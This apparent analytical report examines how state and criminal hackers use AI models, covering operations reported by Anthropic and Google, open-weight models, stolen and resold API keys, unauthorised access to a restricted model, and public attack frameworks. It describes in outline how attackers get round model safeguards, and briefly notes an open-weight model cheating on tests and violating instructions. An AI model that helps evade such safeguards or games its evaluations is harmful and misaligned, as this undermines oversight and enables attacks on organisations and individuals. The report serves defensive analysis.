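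As part of the operation, the attackers broke into at least three companies that run hotel guest Wi-Fi to reach guests of interest. Anthropic notes that Microsoft described this method in July 2026 under the name CaptiveCrunch. This makes Anthropic's description of the operation more likely to be correct, but the account of how much AI contributed is Anthropic's own.

### The possible zero-days from Hunan

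The same report covers a group whose work looks much more like weapons development. Anthropic calls it GTG-10007 and thinks its Chinese-speaking members probably live in Changsha, Hunan province. Two were undergraduates studying computer and communication engineering. One of them had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing at another for an offensive hacking job.

The group had Claude search for vulnerabilities and develop exploits around the clock, even while its members were away. One of these automated projects targeted network appliances (specialised devices, such as firewalls, that manage or protect a network) and produced more than a dozen "possible" zero-day findings in one month.

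Many of the "possible" vulnerabilities in the Hunan findings could turn out to be nonexistent, out of an attacker's reach, or already known to the manufacturer. Only one of Mythos Preview's five reports on curl was a real vulnerability. At that rate, a dozen of the Hunan findings would include two or three real ones, though the share may well be higher for products less heavily audited than curl.

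Even two or three vulnerabilities a month would be a lot for a small team, since the developers who spoke to Ablon and Bogart took about a month on average to find one. But Anthropic doesn't give the size of the Hunan team or its spending on AI, so we can't calculate a cost per vulnerability. Brokers also offer less for exploits against network appliances than for exploits against phones, which suggests that the appliances are easier targets.

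The group did validate some of its other work. It confirmed, in its own laboratory, several previously unknown vulnerabilities in a major security product used to detect intruders. The same research produced working exploits for several families of network and security appliances. Anthropic saw the group try to exploit appliances of those kinds at government organisations in several countries, but does not say whether the attempts worked. A laboratory test is weaker evidence than a real intrusion because the attacker controls the setup.

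This is better evidence than either espionage case that AI has increased the supply of tools. It also suggests that people early in their careers can run a research programme that used to need experienced specialists. But they were hardly beginners, and a student with a security internship and a realistic chance of an offensive hacking job is more likely than most people to notice when a model is wrong.

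The group's connection to the Chinese state is uncertain. Anthropic calls the operation espionage and says the group ran a system to collect material matching state intelligence priorities, such as foreign military publications. But it does not say a government agency directed or paid for the work. The group targeted about 50 organisations around the world and obtained citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency. Yet its members confined their hands-on intrusions to victims in China, which is strange for a foreign intelligence operation. They may have been contractors, or students hoping to impress an employer.

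### What Google has seen

Google reports on many more groups than Anthropic does, usually in less detail. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group said that attackers' real operations had begun to include malware that uses AI to change its behaviour while it runs. Its February 2026 update, covering the last quarter of 2025, described more mundane gains, with attackers becoming more productive at researching targets, deceiving people and developing malware.

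Three news reports list what individual groups did with AI: iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says*, TechNadu's *State-Backed Hackers Use Gemini AI for Cyberattacks Aimed at Cyber Espionage* and SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*. Together with Google's May 2026 report, they give a fair idea of the range of uses.

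| Group | Country | What it used AI for | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| APT27 | China | Building software to manage a network that probably hides where attacks come from | Google Threat Intelligence Group |
| APT41 | China | Debugging exploit code | TechNadu |
| Basin Castle | China | Profiling targets, translating lures, writing malware | SecurityWeek |
| APT42 | Iran | Finding email addresses, researching people, translating lures | SecurityWeek |
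| MuddyCoast | Iran | Writing custom malware | iTnews |
| APT45 | North Korea | Analysing vulnerabilities and checking exploits in bulk | Google Threat Intelligence Group |
| UNC1069 | North Korea | Supporting the theft of cryptocurrency | SecurityWeek |

Much of what state groups have gained from AI is help with routine office work that supports hacking, such as translation and background research. AI reduces the staff time these tasks take, but state agencies could already do them.

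APT45 used AI to analyse vulnerabilities and check whether exploits for them worked, sending thousands of repetitive requests. Google Threat Intelligence Group thinks this gave the group a stronger collection of exploits than it could practically have managed without AI. Most of the labour saved was probably routine testing. Because many attacks rely on old flaws, such a collection can be valuable even to a group that never discovers a new one.

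MuddyCoast comes closest to having gained a new ability. It had relied on publicly available tools but, according to iTnews, used Gemini to develop custom malware, including software for controlling infected computers. Security companies know the public tools well, so custom malware may stay hidden for longer. But stronger state groups had possessed this ability for years, and MuddyCoast could presumably have acquired it by hiring a few good programmers.

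A suspected Chinese attacker also asked Gemini for help at many stages of an operation, with particular interest in cloud systems and other technology that seemed unfamiliar to them. An attacker at a large agency could have asked a colleague for this help.

Google's May report describes another suspected Chinese attacker who directed AI agents at a Japanese technology company and a cybersecurity platform in East Asia. The agents looked for weaknesses and tested what they found with little supervision. Google does not report a successful break-in at either target.

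Google's evidence probably overrepresents careless attackers here too, because a cautious intelligence agency has good reason not to reveal its work to an American company. iTnews reports that one attacker asked for help with a script containing its encryption keys and the addresses of its control servers, which helped Google disrupt the campaign.

### Russian attacks on Ukraine

In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team described LameHug, malware that used the open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder to generate commands. It is one of the earliest published cases of a state group using an AI model inside malware. Mishcon de Reya's *Russian "LameHug" malware uses GenAI to automate attacks* (2025) notes that the Ukrainian team attributed LameHug to Russian government hackers without publishing its reasons. The Record's *Ukraine says Russia is deploying AI-powered malware on the battlefield*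 names the alleged culprit as APT28, a group linked to the GRU.

Commands that a model writes on the spot are less predictable than commands stored in the program, so they may be harder for security products to recognise, which would improve the malware's quality. It is unclear whether LameHug achieved much this way, and Ukraine's attribution is hard to judge without the evidence behind it.

Google found a cruder use of AI in two other malware families, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, which attackers linked to Russia used against Ukrainian organisations. A model had written large amounts of harmless filler to disguise the programs' purpose. Producing such filler with AI takes almost no effort, but in CANFAIL the model also left comments explaining that the filler did nothing, which could help investigators.

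According to The Record, Ukraine's National Security and Defence Council said in a 2026 report that Russian operators also used AI to improve existing malware, including an implant called ScopeCreep, and that AI now gives attackers a strategic advantage. The council argues that defenders mostly use AI to process data and handle routine tasks. Ukraine has an interest in presenting the threat as serious because it depends on foreign help, but it also has more experience of Russian cyberattacks than any other country.

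Ilves and Rogers (2026) write in *Ukraine Combats AI Cyberattacks* that hackers associated with the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, or with the Russian General Staff use AI agents that move through a victim's network on their own. The agents report back to people, who decide whether to steal data, plant malware or shut a service down. This division of labour resembles the one in GTG-1002.

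Ilves and Rogers also say AI caused a 2,500 per cent rise in low-severity attacks in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous year. That would mean 26 attacks for every one before. Low-severity attacks are the easiest to automate, and better monitoring would also increase the count. The figure suggests a large change in scale, but a rise in minor incidents can't show that Russia's best tools became cheaper to build.

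Some groups have used AI throughout their attacks. CSO Online's *Russia-aligned crime group Greyvibe extensively uses AI in attacks* (2026) describes a previously undocumented group that the security company WithSecure found attacking private, government and military organisations in Ukraine. Greyvibe used AI for everything from deceptive emails to malware and the servers behind it. AI might have brought in new attackers in this case, but Greyvibe may also be an older group that nobody had noticed. Its relationship with the Russian government is unclear.

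### Does Sandworm use AI to build its tools?

As far as is known in early December 2026, no public report has shown that Sandworm benefits from AI. This gap is awkward because people often compare what AI can now do in days with Sandworm's work.

The Russian cases above are poor substitutes for evidence about Sandworm itself. APT28 and Sandworm both belong to the GRU, but Mandiant's *APT44* (2024) shows them as separate units, so LameHug is evidence about a different unit. Ilves and Rogers refer to the General Staff, which includes the GRU, without naming a unit, so the hackers they describe may or may not include Sandworm.

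Midnight Blizzard is even further removed from Sandworm. It belongs to a different service and specialises in espionage, whereas Sandworm is best known for sabotage. Espionage requires implants that survive for months and people to read what they collect, so AI that repairs malware and sorts email helps with two of the biggest tasks. An AI agent that rebuilds implants would have saved Sandworm little of the roughly fourteen months it apparently spent learning to operate the power companies' equipment before the 2015 blackout.

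GTG-20006 took only days to work out the design of an unfamiliar drone vision system from stolen software. If AI made that speed possible, it might also help a saboteur learn how a substation works. But Anthropic doesn't estimate how long the drone work would have taken without AI. Studying software on one's own computer is also easier than learning how a live industrial control system will respond.

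In a recent operation, Sandworm appears to have saved time by using access that another group had already gained, which requires no AI. Antoniuk (2026), in *Russian hackers teamed up to wipe data at Ukrainian grain firm*, reports findings by the Slovak security company ESET about an attack on a Ukrainian grain logistics company. UAC-0099, another Russia-aligned group, got in through a deceptive email in July 2025 and apparently passed its access to Sandworm, which released a wiper there in September.

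The attackers at the grain company also used an implant that ESET had never seen elsewhere, so someone had built or adapted a new tool. ESET could not tell which of the two groups mainly operated it. A new implant isn't a sign of AI use, because Russian groups were writing their own long before capable models existed.

In ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, John Hultquist of Google says it is now safe to assume that every attacker uses AI in some way and has benefited, which goes further than the public evidence. I think he is probably right about Sandworm, because it would be odd for one of Russia's most active hacking teams to ignore tools that its sister unit allegedly uses. But using AI in some way could mean translating emails, so we can't infer that Sandworm can build a wiper faster, let alone malware for a power grid.

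The lack of evidence is also a weak reason to think that Sandworm isn't using AI. If it ran an open-weight model on its own computers, neither Anthropic nor Google would see the requests, and investigators would have only the finished malware to examine.

### New abilities or fewer people?

In the public cases, groups that already had skilled staff mostly used AI to do the same work with less labour. GTG-1002 used familiar tools against many organisations at once, and GTG-20006 automated the maintenance of tools it would otherwise have repaired by hand. An intelligence agency can use the labour it saves to add targets or to give its best people more time on the hardest ones.

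AI also saves state groups time reading stolen data. GTG-1002 had Claude sort stolen data by intelligence value, and GTG-20006 used AI to extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes. A spy agency may steal far more than its analysts can read, in which case a break-in is of little use until someone finds the important messages. AI could therefore make espionage more productive even if every exploit and implant cost as much as before.

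The clearest new abilities appear among groups that started with less: MuddyCoast with its custom malware, the Chinese attacker working on unfamiliar cloud systems, and perhaps the Hunan students. This fits CSIS's expectation that mid-tier groups gain most. None of these cases shows AI giving the strongest state groups a kind of weapon they lacked. The confirmed vulnerabilities from Hunan come closest to adding to the supply of high-end tools, but that group may not have been a state group.

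Using AI also exposed these groups to a new risk. Unlike writing an implant in a government office, it can leave a record with a foreign company. GTG-1002 left such a record with Anthropic, which spent ten days mapping the campaign, closing accounts and notifying victims. If a group has to abandon an operation because its AI supplier noticed it, the loss may outweigh months of saved wages. The best-staffed agencies therefore have a reason to be selective about which models they use and for what, even when a commercial model would be cheaper.

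## How do attackers get hold of capable models?

An attacker who runs an open-weight model on private computers leaves no record with an AI company, but the best open-weight models are several months behind the best commercial ones. Criminals also trade in stolen and resold access to commercial models. In April 2026, a group of outsiders gained access to a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to sell.

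| Route | Price | How long access lasts | Strength of the model | Risk of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | List price | Until the developer closes it | Best public models, with safeguards | High, because the developer can monitor requests |
| Stolen API key | Free to the thief | Weeks in the known cases | Whatever the owner could use, with safeguards | Lower at first, but the developer still has logs |
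| Illicit resale | Supposedly discounted | As long as the seller has working keys | Uncertain, and perhaps not the model advertised | High, because the seller may rob the buyer |
| Restricted model, without permission | No known market price | At least two weeks in the known case | Among the strongest | Unclear |
| Open-weight model | Cost of computing | Permanent | About 4 to 7 months behind | Low on private computers |

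### Ordinary accounts

The obvious way for attackers to get a capable model is to sign up and pay for it, and money is rarely the obstacle. GPT-6.2 Astra took control of AISI's hardest simulated network for a median of $168 in model usage. But ordinary customers can't count on that performance, because AISI tested the model with its cyber safeguards off and warns that the results don't reflect what it does with them on. AISI doesn't say how much worse a member of the public would do.

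An account can also stop working for reasons unrelated to the attacker. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce told Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. The company couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone, as Woodward and Rogoyski describe. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. Any attacker who relied on those models lost access too, because Anthropic doesn't give out copies of them.

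### Stolen keys

According to Anthropic, someone who steals an API key can resell it in established criminal markets, run AI agents at the owner's expense, and disguise their activity as the owner's.

The value of the free computing depends on the attack. Saving $168 on computing matters little to a criminal hoping for a $1.5 million ransom. But probing thousands of systems with Claude Opus 4.5 could cost more than $100,000, and passing that bill to a stranger lets people attack on a scale they couldn't otherwise afford. A state agency can pay for its own computing, so it probably values the cover more than the savings.

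The ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for roughly three weeks. During that time they broke into a French retail chain, probed an identity platform and continued their attack on a nonprofit they had already breached. Frkoo also kept working on the shop for stolen payment cards. The hacktivist who attacked European political parties used stolen keys for a month. Anthropic selected these cases because they were notable, so most stolen keys may stop working much sooner.

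The owner or the AI company can cancel a stolen key at any time, and the attacker then has to find another. Heavy use makes the owner more likely to notice the bill. A stolen key also leaves the model's safeguards in place. It hides who is making the requests but not what they ask for, and Anthropic was later able to describe the hacktivist's targets and tools in detail.

The Russian-speaking criminal Anthropic calls GTG-50020 attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and found ordinary access to models much easier to steal than special access. After breaking into one AI vendor, the attacker took its keys for several providers' models and used them to continue attacking that vendor and unrelated victims. But the attacker never reached the unreleased Claude model. The keys came from customers, and Anthropic says the attacker never got into its systems. One criminal's failure is weak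 evidence of what an intelligence agency could do with more time and perhaps an insider's help.

### Illicit resale

Attackers who can't steal keys themselves can buy access. Brokers sell stolen keys and login sessions to fraudulent resellers, who sell cheap access and replace each key when its allowance runs out. Customers don't lose access whenever somebody cancels a key, but they have to trust a criminal to provide what they paid for.

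GTG-50021, a group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers, offered cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole the customers' Anthropic login details, which the group sold to other resellers. Some of these customers may have been ordinary programmers looking for a discount.

Anthropic doesn't give prices, so we can't compare the supposed discount with the risk. Even a 90 per cent discount is worthless if the substitute model can't finish the attack. Resale could still bring in new attackers, because the buyer doesn't need to know how to steal a key. A state group has much less reason to buy this way, since the reseller may be able to read everything that passes through its system.

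### Restricted models

Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April 2026 through Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software. According to Just Security, access went to 11 founding partners and 40 other organisations. OpenAI runs a similar programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. Both programmes are meant to give defenders a head start before attackers get equally capable models.

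Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) describes a handful of people in a private online forum who gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it and had used it regularly since. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, adds that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group still had access when Bloomberg published its story two weeks later.

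SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account. These are good evidence that the group could use the model, but there is much less evidence about what it used the model for. Bloomberg's source said the group had not used it for cybersecurity purposes. People with unauthorised access to a model known for hacking have an obvious reason to say that, although none of these reports links them to an attack. Anthropic said it was investigating possible access through a supplier's systems and had no indication that the activity went further.

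David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. He argued that if members of an online forum could reach the model, China already had. He offered no direct evidence that an intelligence agency had tried to bribe or hack a contractor, though one certainly could. He was unsure how much of the model's supposed danger was marketing.

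Lindner's point about numbers may help explain why these outsiders succeeded where GTG-50020 failed. Dozens of organisations were already using Mythos Preview, while an unreleased model probably has far fewer users outside the company. Giving more partners access helps defenders, but each partner is also another route through which attackers could reach the model.

The restriction still gave defenders some time. Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Within weeks, though, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was nearly as good as the restricted model. *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (Axios, 2026) concluded from GPT-5.5's test results that the head start was disappearing faster than expected. But GPT-5.5 was a commercial model, so OpenAI could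 still monitor its users and close their accounts.

### Open-weight models

In August 2026 the Chinese company Zhipu AI, also known as Z.ai, released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that can build complete exploits by itself. Fasano and colleagues, writing for Anthropic, say attackers now have the kind of model Glasswing was preparing for. In their simulated tests, simple methods defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards.

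Anthropic competes with Zhipu AI, but other testers have also found that Chinese open-weight models refuse very few requests. The nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.3's predecessor refused none of the offensive tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

AISI estimated in July that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind on offensive tasks, and said in December that the gap had broadly held. Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 near the slower end of that range. By that estimate, GLM-5.3 is level with the best commercial models of January or February, 6 to 7 months before its release and before Mythos Preview. This is less alarming than Anthropic's account, which treats GLM-5.3 as similarly capable to Mythos Preview.

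The newest comparison is between Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Mythos 5, which is about five months older. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi took over a small simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts, and Mythos 5 did so in 2 of 10. On a harder version of the network, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 never did. These differences are too small to show that Kimi is better.

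Each successful Kimi attack cost about $42. If failed attempts cost the same, the average cost per success, including failures, is about $140 on the easier network and $420 on the harder one. Neither model got through Zero Energy, AISI's hardest network. The NCSC expects open-weight models to match today's best commercial models in 2027.

Open-weight models can now produce exploits for major browsers too. In July, Kimi K3 had not completed any Chrome exploits in the ExploitBench test. By October, GLM-5.3 had built working attacks on six recent releases of the Firefox browser, according to *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026). The model used security fixes that Mozilla, Firefox's developer, had published but not yet delivered to users. A victim only had to open a web page for the attacker to read their files and steal their saved passwords.

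The attack used about $1,000 of computing, enough to pay an exploit developer for a day and a quarter at the rate in Ablon and Bogart's study. The Chrome and Firefox tests differ too much to measure progress precisely, but an open-weight model could help someone who needed a browser exploit much more in October than in July.

Glasswing's head start can also help attackers. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, and attackers can use each published fix to target users who haven't installed it.

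### Why a developer cannot take an open-weight model back

A company that runs its own model controls access to it, so it can monitor requests, block dangerous answers, ban users and withdraw the model. It loses this control if it releases the model's weights for anyone to download. People can then remove the safeguards, share copies and run the model on private systems that the developer can't see. If the developer deletes the files from its website, existing copies remain.

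These properties also attract legitimate users. AISI notes that an organisation can run an open-weight model without sending its data to anyone, and that no supplier can change or discontinue it. Defenders also benefit. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models to help fend off the attack by OpenAI's agents in July.

Running the largest models costs money, even if the files are free. Kimi K3, on which K3.1 Pro is based, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numerical values that determine how a model behaves. Even at half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, far more than fits in a home computer's memory. A state agency can buy the specialised machines it needs, but a criminal would more likely rent them or pay a company that already hosts the model, which again creates an account and a payment record. The company could close the account, but the criminal could use the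 same model elsewhere.

Open-weight models aren't always reliable either. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on tests by the security company Irregular, in which GLM-5.3 carried out multi-stage attacks but violated its instructions in separate evaluations. An attacker who can't trust a model to follow instructions has to spend time checking its work, as the Chinese group that used Claude in 2025 did.

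A developer's best chance to limit misuse comes before release. Moonshot says it deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits before publishing the model's files, according to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The model still matched Mythos 5 on AISI's networks without refusing any task. Moonshot's claim could be true despite this result, because an attacker can take over a weakly protected network without writing a new exploit. The reduction may therefore make the model less useful for building sophisticated tools while doing little to prevent ordinary break-ins.

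Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, is one way to narrow the gap. It gives a company some of a stronger model's skill without repeating all the research behind it. But if the stronger model refuses to help with hacking, the weaker one can't learn much about hacking from it. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was so far behind on exploits, although the evidence is indirect. If so, safeguards on commercial models also slow the progress of competing models in hacking, including those released openly.

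### What safeguards add to an attacker's costs

A safeguard can make an attempt fail, and it can also cost the attacker the account. If we add the account to the earlier formula for the cost of a success, we get:

Cost per success = (cost of an attempt + chance of losing the account × cost of a new one) ÷ chance of success

Suppose an attack costs $168 and would always work without safeguards, and a replacement account costs $500 (an invented figure). If safeguards stop half of the attempts and each failure costs the attacker an account, a success costs $836 on average, which is about five times the original price but still cheap. If safeguards stop 99 attempts in 100, a success costs $66,300, more than twice the labour cost of an exploit in Ablon and Bogart's study. The example shows that safeguards have to stop nearly all attempts to make an attack expensive.

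An attacker can avoid these costs whenever an open-weight model can do the same job. On the easier of the two networks in AISI's December test, Kimi K3.1 Pro would succeed for about $140, so even perfect safeguards on commercial models wouldn't keep the price of such an attack above that for long. On a network like Zero Energy, attackers don't yet have an open-weight alternative. Safeguards on the best models therefore raise the cost of difficult attacks most, and mainly in the months before open-weight models catch up.

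Identity checks probably deter beginners more than professionals. GTG-50020 ran an automated operation that created verified accounts on financial exchanges and online marketplaces, so at least one criminal already knew how to get past checks in other industries. A beginner would have to learn this or pay someone who could do it. Programmes like Glasswing are harder to enter because applicants must be established organisations, but the Mythos incident shows that an outsider may get in through a supplier.

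A state group that is banned from a model loses what it paid for the account and may also have to abandon its operation. A criminal attacking thousands of websites loses much less and can start again with another API key.

Safeguards also hinder people who aren't attackers. Martin reports that Anthropic said in December it would block all customers from using Claude for work on breaking encryption. Under a rule like that, the company doesn't have to tell researchers and attackers apart, but defenders lose the model's help too.

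### Why Anthropic found no attacks using its strongest models

Anthropic says it found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models in the operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

There is some evidence that access controls work. Anthropic says safeguards greatly reduce what attackers can do with these models, and GTG-50020 wanted a better model than it could get. Anthropic also caught one case of illicit distillation involving Fable or a Mythos-class model, so its monitoring detects at least some misuse of its strongest models. But distillation usually takes a very large number of requests, and a single careful intrusion would be harder to notice.

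The second reading is that attackers used the models and Anthropic didn't see it. The group that reached Mythos Preview kept its access for at least two weeks, apparently without Anthropic stopping it. Its members showed the model to a journalist, which skilled spies might not have done. Anthropic also has agreements with some business customers under which it doesn't keep their data, which makes past misuse harder to find. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company introduced a system that combines such agreements with automated monitoring. That should help from now on, but it can't recover records that Anthropic didn't keep.

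The first reading is more convincing for ordinary criminals. They had cheaper models that were good enough for their attacks, and many made mistakes that would probably have exposed them. It is less convincing for a patient intelligence agency, which would use a stolen model sparingly and only against important targets. Anthropic's finding makes widespread misuse of its strongest models unlikely over those months, but it can't rule out a few successful operations by people who knew how to stay hidden.

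## What do state programmes and purpose-built attack systems add?

A government can use a capable model without an account with an AI company. It can run an open-weight model on its own machines, connect it to its own tools, and have its experts catch the model's mistakes.

An intelligence agency can also give the model material that ordinary customers don't have, such as stolen source code and records of earlier break-ins. I suspect the source code is the most valuable. Mythos Preview found only one minor vulnerability in curl, probably because so many people had already examined curl's code. Far fewer people have examined private code, so even an older model might find more vulnerabilities in it.

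Secrecy is another reason to keep the model in-house. RUSI's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, warns that governments sending sensitive source code to an AI supplier have to trust its security, staff and future owners. The warning concerns British defence, but an attacking agency has the same problem, because its requests could reveal its targets and the flaws it knows about.

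The commentary proposes a platform that sends ordinary work to the best commercial models and secret work to models on government machines. It would also make it easier to change suppliers. But state-controlled computing is scarce even in a rich country. In its plans, the British government expects it to be the smallest part of the UK's total AI computing.

### The United States

American agencies can also get help directly from the leading AI developers. In June, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had sent about six engineers to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications and hacks foreign adversaries. Ferreira (2026), in *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, and Сизов (2026), in *АНБ готує Anthropic Mythos для використання в кіберопераціях*, both relay the story.

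The two accounts differ on what the NSA does with the model. Ferreira's headline refers to offensive operations, while Сизов writes that it was unclear whether the agency was using Mythos or the engineers in actual hacking. Сизов's more cautious account seems safer, since the Financial Times relied on anonymous sources. Sending engineers is good evidence that the NSA wanted to use the model, but not evidence of how well the model worked.

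*Военные США думали, что избавились от Anthropic* (Antipov, 2026), published on a Russian trade site in August, reports that the NSA was secretly testing Mythos on Russian, Chinese, North Korean and Iranian networks. I put little weight on this without a second source, and "testing" could mean anything from a scan to a break-in.

The clearest result comes from an authorised attack on the United States' own classified systems. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, reports that, according to an American official, the model found vulnerabilities in them. These systems are probably harder targets than the small simulated networks in AISI's early tests. But a government can give its own testers access that a foreign attacker would first have to gain, and the model may have found flaws without exploiting them.

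The NSA's access to models is also less reliable than its closeness to Anthropic suggests. It was reportedly using Mythos in April despite a federal ban on Anthropic's technology, which followed a dispute over mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. In June, parts of the agency lost access to the newer Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits, according to *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026). An agency that loses a model during an operation has to switch to another or wait.

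Public spending is weaker evidence of attack capability than these reports. DARPA, the American military's research agency, created the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition to build systems that find and repair vulnerabilities automatically. Finding flaws is useful for attack as well as defence, but a competition or contract only shows what a government hopes to develop. To judge whether the spending made weapons cheaper, we would need to know what the systems built and how much staff time they saved.

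### China and Russia

According to RUSI, the Chinese company 360 Digital Security Group says it has made significant progress with its own system for finding vulnerabilities. Without a count of confirmed flaws and the cost of finding them, we can't tell whether the system is cheaper than a team of researchers. A security company can also use such a system to protect its customers, so the system isn't in itself evidence of a state weapon.

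More direct evidence comes from Google, which found signs that a group linked to China was building its own automated attack framework, probably for espionage (Markovic, 2026, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*). These signs are weaker evidence than a successful attack with the framework would be.

The public knows very little about what Russia's government is building for itself. Google has not linked exploit_agent, which contains comments in Russian, to any government. The best evidence of Russian skill is GTG-20006, the espionage operation that, according to Anthropic, had automated workflows ranging from creating malware to stealing data.

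This suggests that Russian spies can build a good harness, but theirs relied on an American model. After Anthropic cut off their access, they could have connected the same workflows to an open-weight model, perhaps with worse results, but we don't know whether they did.

### What extra labour would give a state

*The End of the Gray Zone* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026) argues that limits on human labour have kept cyber weapons from deciding wars. A military can attack only as many targets as its analysts can study, and after using a tool it may have to wait for developers to build another. If AI did that work, the military could attack many more targets without hiring more people. Bahrami and colleagues expect such attacks to come faster than the victim can repair the damage, so even temporary damage would in effect be permanent.

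That would be a big change from Sandworm's record. Sandworm spent 19 months preparing its first blackout, which lasted up to six hours. Keeping the power off for a week would take 28 six-hour blackouts in a row, against an increasingly alert victim.

Some of the obstacles that Bahrami and colleagues list have little to do with labour. For example, a government that reveals a cyber weapon to deter an enemy also helps the enemy defend against it. AI could speed up building a replacement, but it can't make the original secret again. Two of the paper's five authors work at Dreadnode, which builds offensive AI agents, so they have a stake in the argument.

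Bahrami and colleagues' most recent example of a well-timed operation is an American one, in which Caracas briefly lost power while US forces were entering Venezuela. They list it among conventional cyber operations and don't credit it to AI. They are unsure whether anyone could repeat it.

Two former American officials, interviewed in ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power* after Anthropic announced its Mythos model, expect quieter uses. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser who now advises Anthropic, thinks a state would probably use such a model to spy or to gain access for later use. Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official, thinks AI could help most with staying hidden after a break-in, and expects a smaller improvement in the last step, such as copying data out. If they are right, public reports will miss much of what states gain, because these uses work only while nobody notices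 them.

Sulmeyer also says that attackers have a great advantage when they alone know about a flaw. The NSA can't count on that advantage with Mythos, because software makers are using the same model to find and fix flaws. In Ablon and Bogart's data, outsiders found fewer than 6 per cent of the collected vulnerabilities in a typical year. At that rate, and if nothing else exposed them, half of a collection would still be secret after about 11 years. If shared models raised the rate to 50 per cent, only half would still be secret after one year. A state could then find zero-days more cheaply but would have to replace them more often.

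### Attack frameworks that anyone can download

A public attack framework is a ready-made harness. The user chooses a model and a target, and the framework divides the job into tasks, runs security tools and records what it finds. Anthropic says one such framework, PentAGI, gives anyone much of the machinery the Chinese group GTG-1002 used in 2025.

Artex shows how quickly such a framework can spread. According to Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026), someone using a pseudonym published Artex in July 2026 as a free tool for authorised security tests. Within weeks, criminals and China-linked groups were using it in attacks. Markovic reports a November FBI warning that attackers had used it since at least August against organisations in finance, government, defence, healthcare and energy. By then, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) had published advice from Google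 and its security firm Mandiant on defending against such frameworks. Marchive's *La vague de l’AI agentique offensive s’étend* (2026) reports that the attacks were still spreading on 1 December.

Cisco Talos also found more than 700 PentAGI installations that anyone could reach over the internet. That count is a poor estimate of the number of attackers, because many of the installations may belong to legitimate testers and a careful criminal would keep theirs hidden.

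The frameworks mostly save time on ordinary break-ins. Cisco Talos, which sells protection against them, says Artex speeds up work that may have taken skilled teams hours or days, much less than the months in the claim about cyber weapons. According to Markovic, these tools can find and exploit simple vulnerabilities, which also suggests they add speed and scale more than quality.

RUSI compares the new tools with Metasploit and other hacking programs that became common in the 2000s. Attackers and defenders both adopted those programs, and skill still mattered. I think this comparison understates what has changed for beginners. Users of the older programs generally had to decide what to do next, while Artex needs little input once started. A beginner may therefore get further with Artex, though not as far as an expert who can recognise when the model has gone wrong.

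More capable attackers also use public frameworks, and sometimes modify them. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) describes an attacker who used a customised version of PentAGI to scan organisations in Asia for about a month. Another attacker used CAIRN, a similar framework, during an intrusion in the American aerospace sector.

### Criminal chatbots and spyware companies

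People who don't want to set up a framework can pay for a criminal chatbot. Sellers advertise these chatbots as AI without safeguards and often claim to have built the model themselves. But one such service, Xanthorox, ran on open-source tools and public models such as Google's Gemini, according to ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks*.

Xanthorox's customers were therefore paying for convenience and access to somebody else's model. If Google closed the accounts behind the service, its sellers would have to find new ones or switch to a weaker model. We can't tell from one case how many criminal chatbots repackage other models, but many probably do, because training a competitive model costs far more than reselling one, and customers can't easily tell the difference.

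A chatbot like this can still bring in new attackers, because a beginner may pay someone who has already connected the tools and got past the safeguards. An expert gains less, because the service is unlikely to have a better model than the expert could get elsewhere.

Commercial spyware companies have the skilled staff that most criminal groups lack. Anthropic lists spyware companies among the users it caught misusing Claude. That alone doesn't show that AI made their exploits cheaper, because these companies also need ordinary software, such as the control panels their customers use, and may have used Claude for that.

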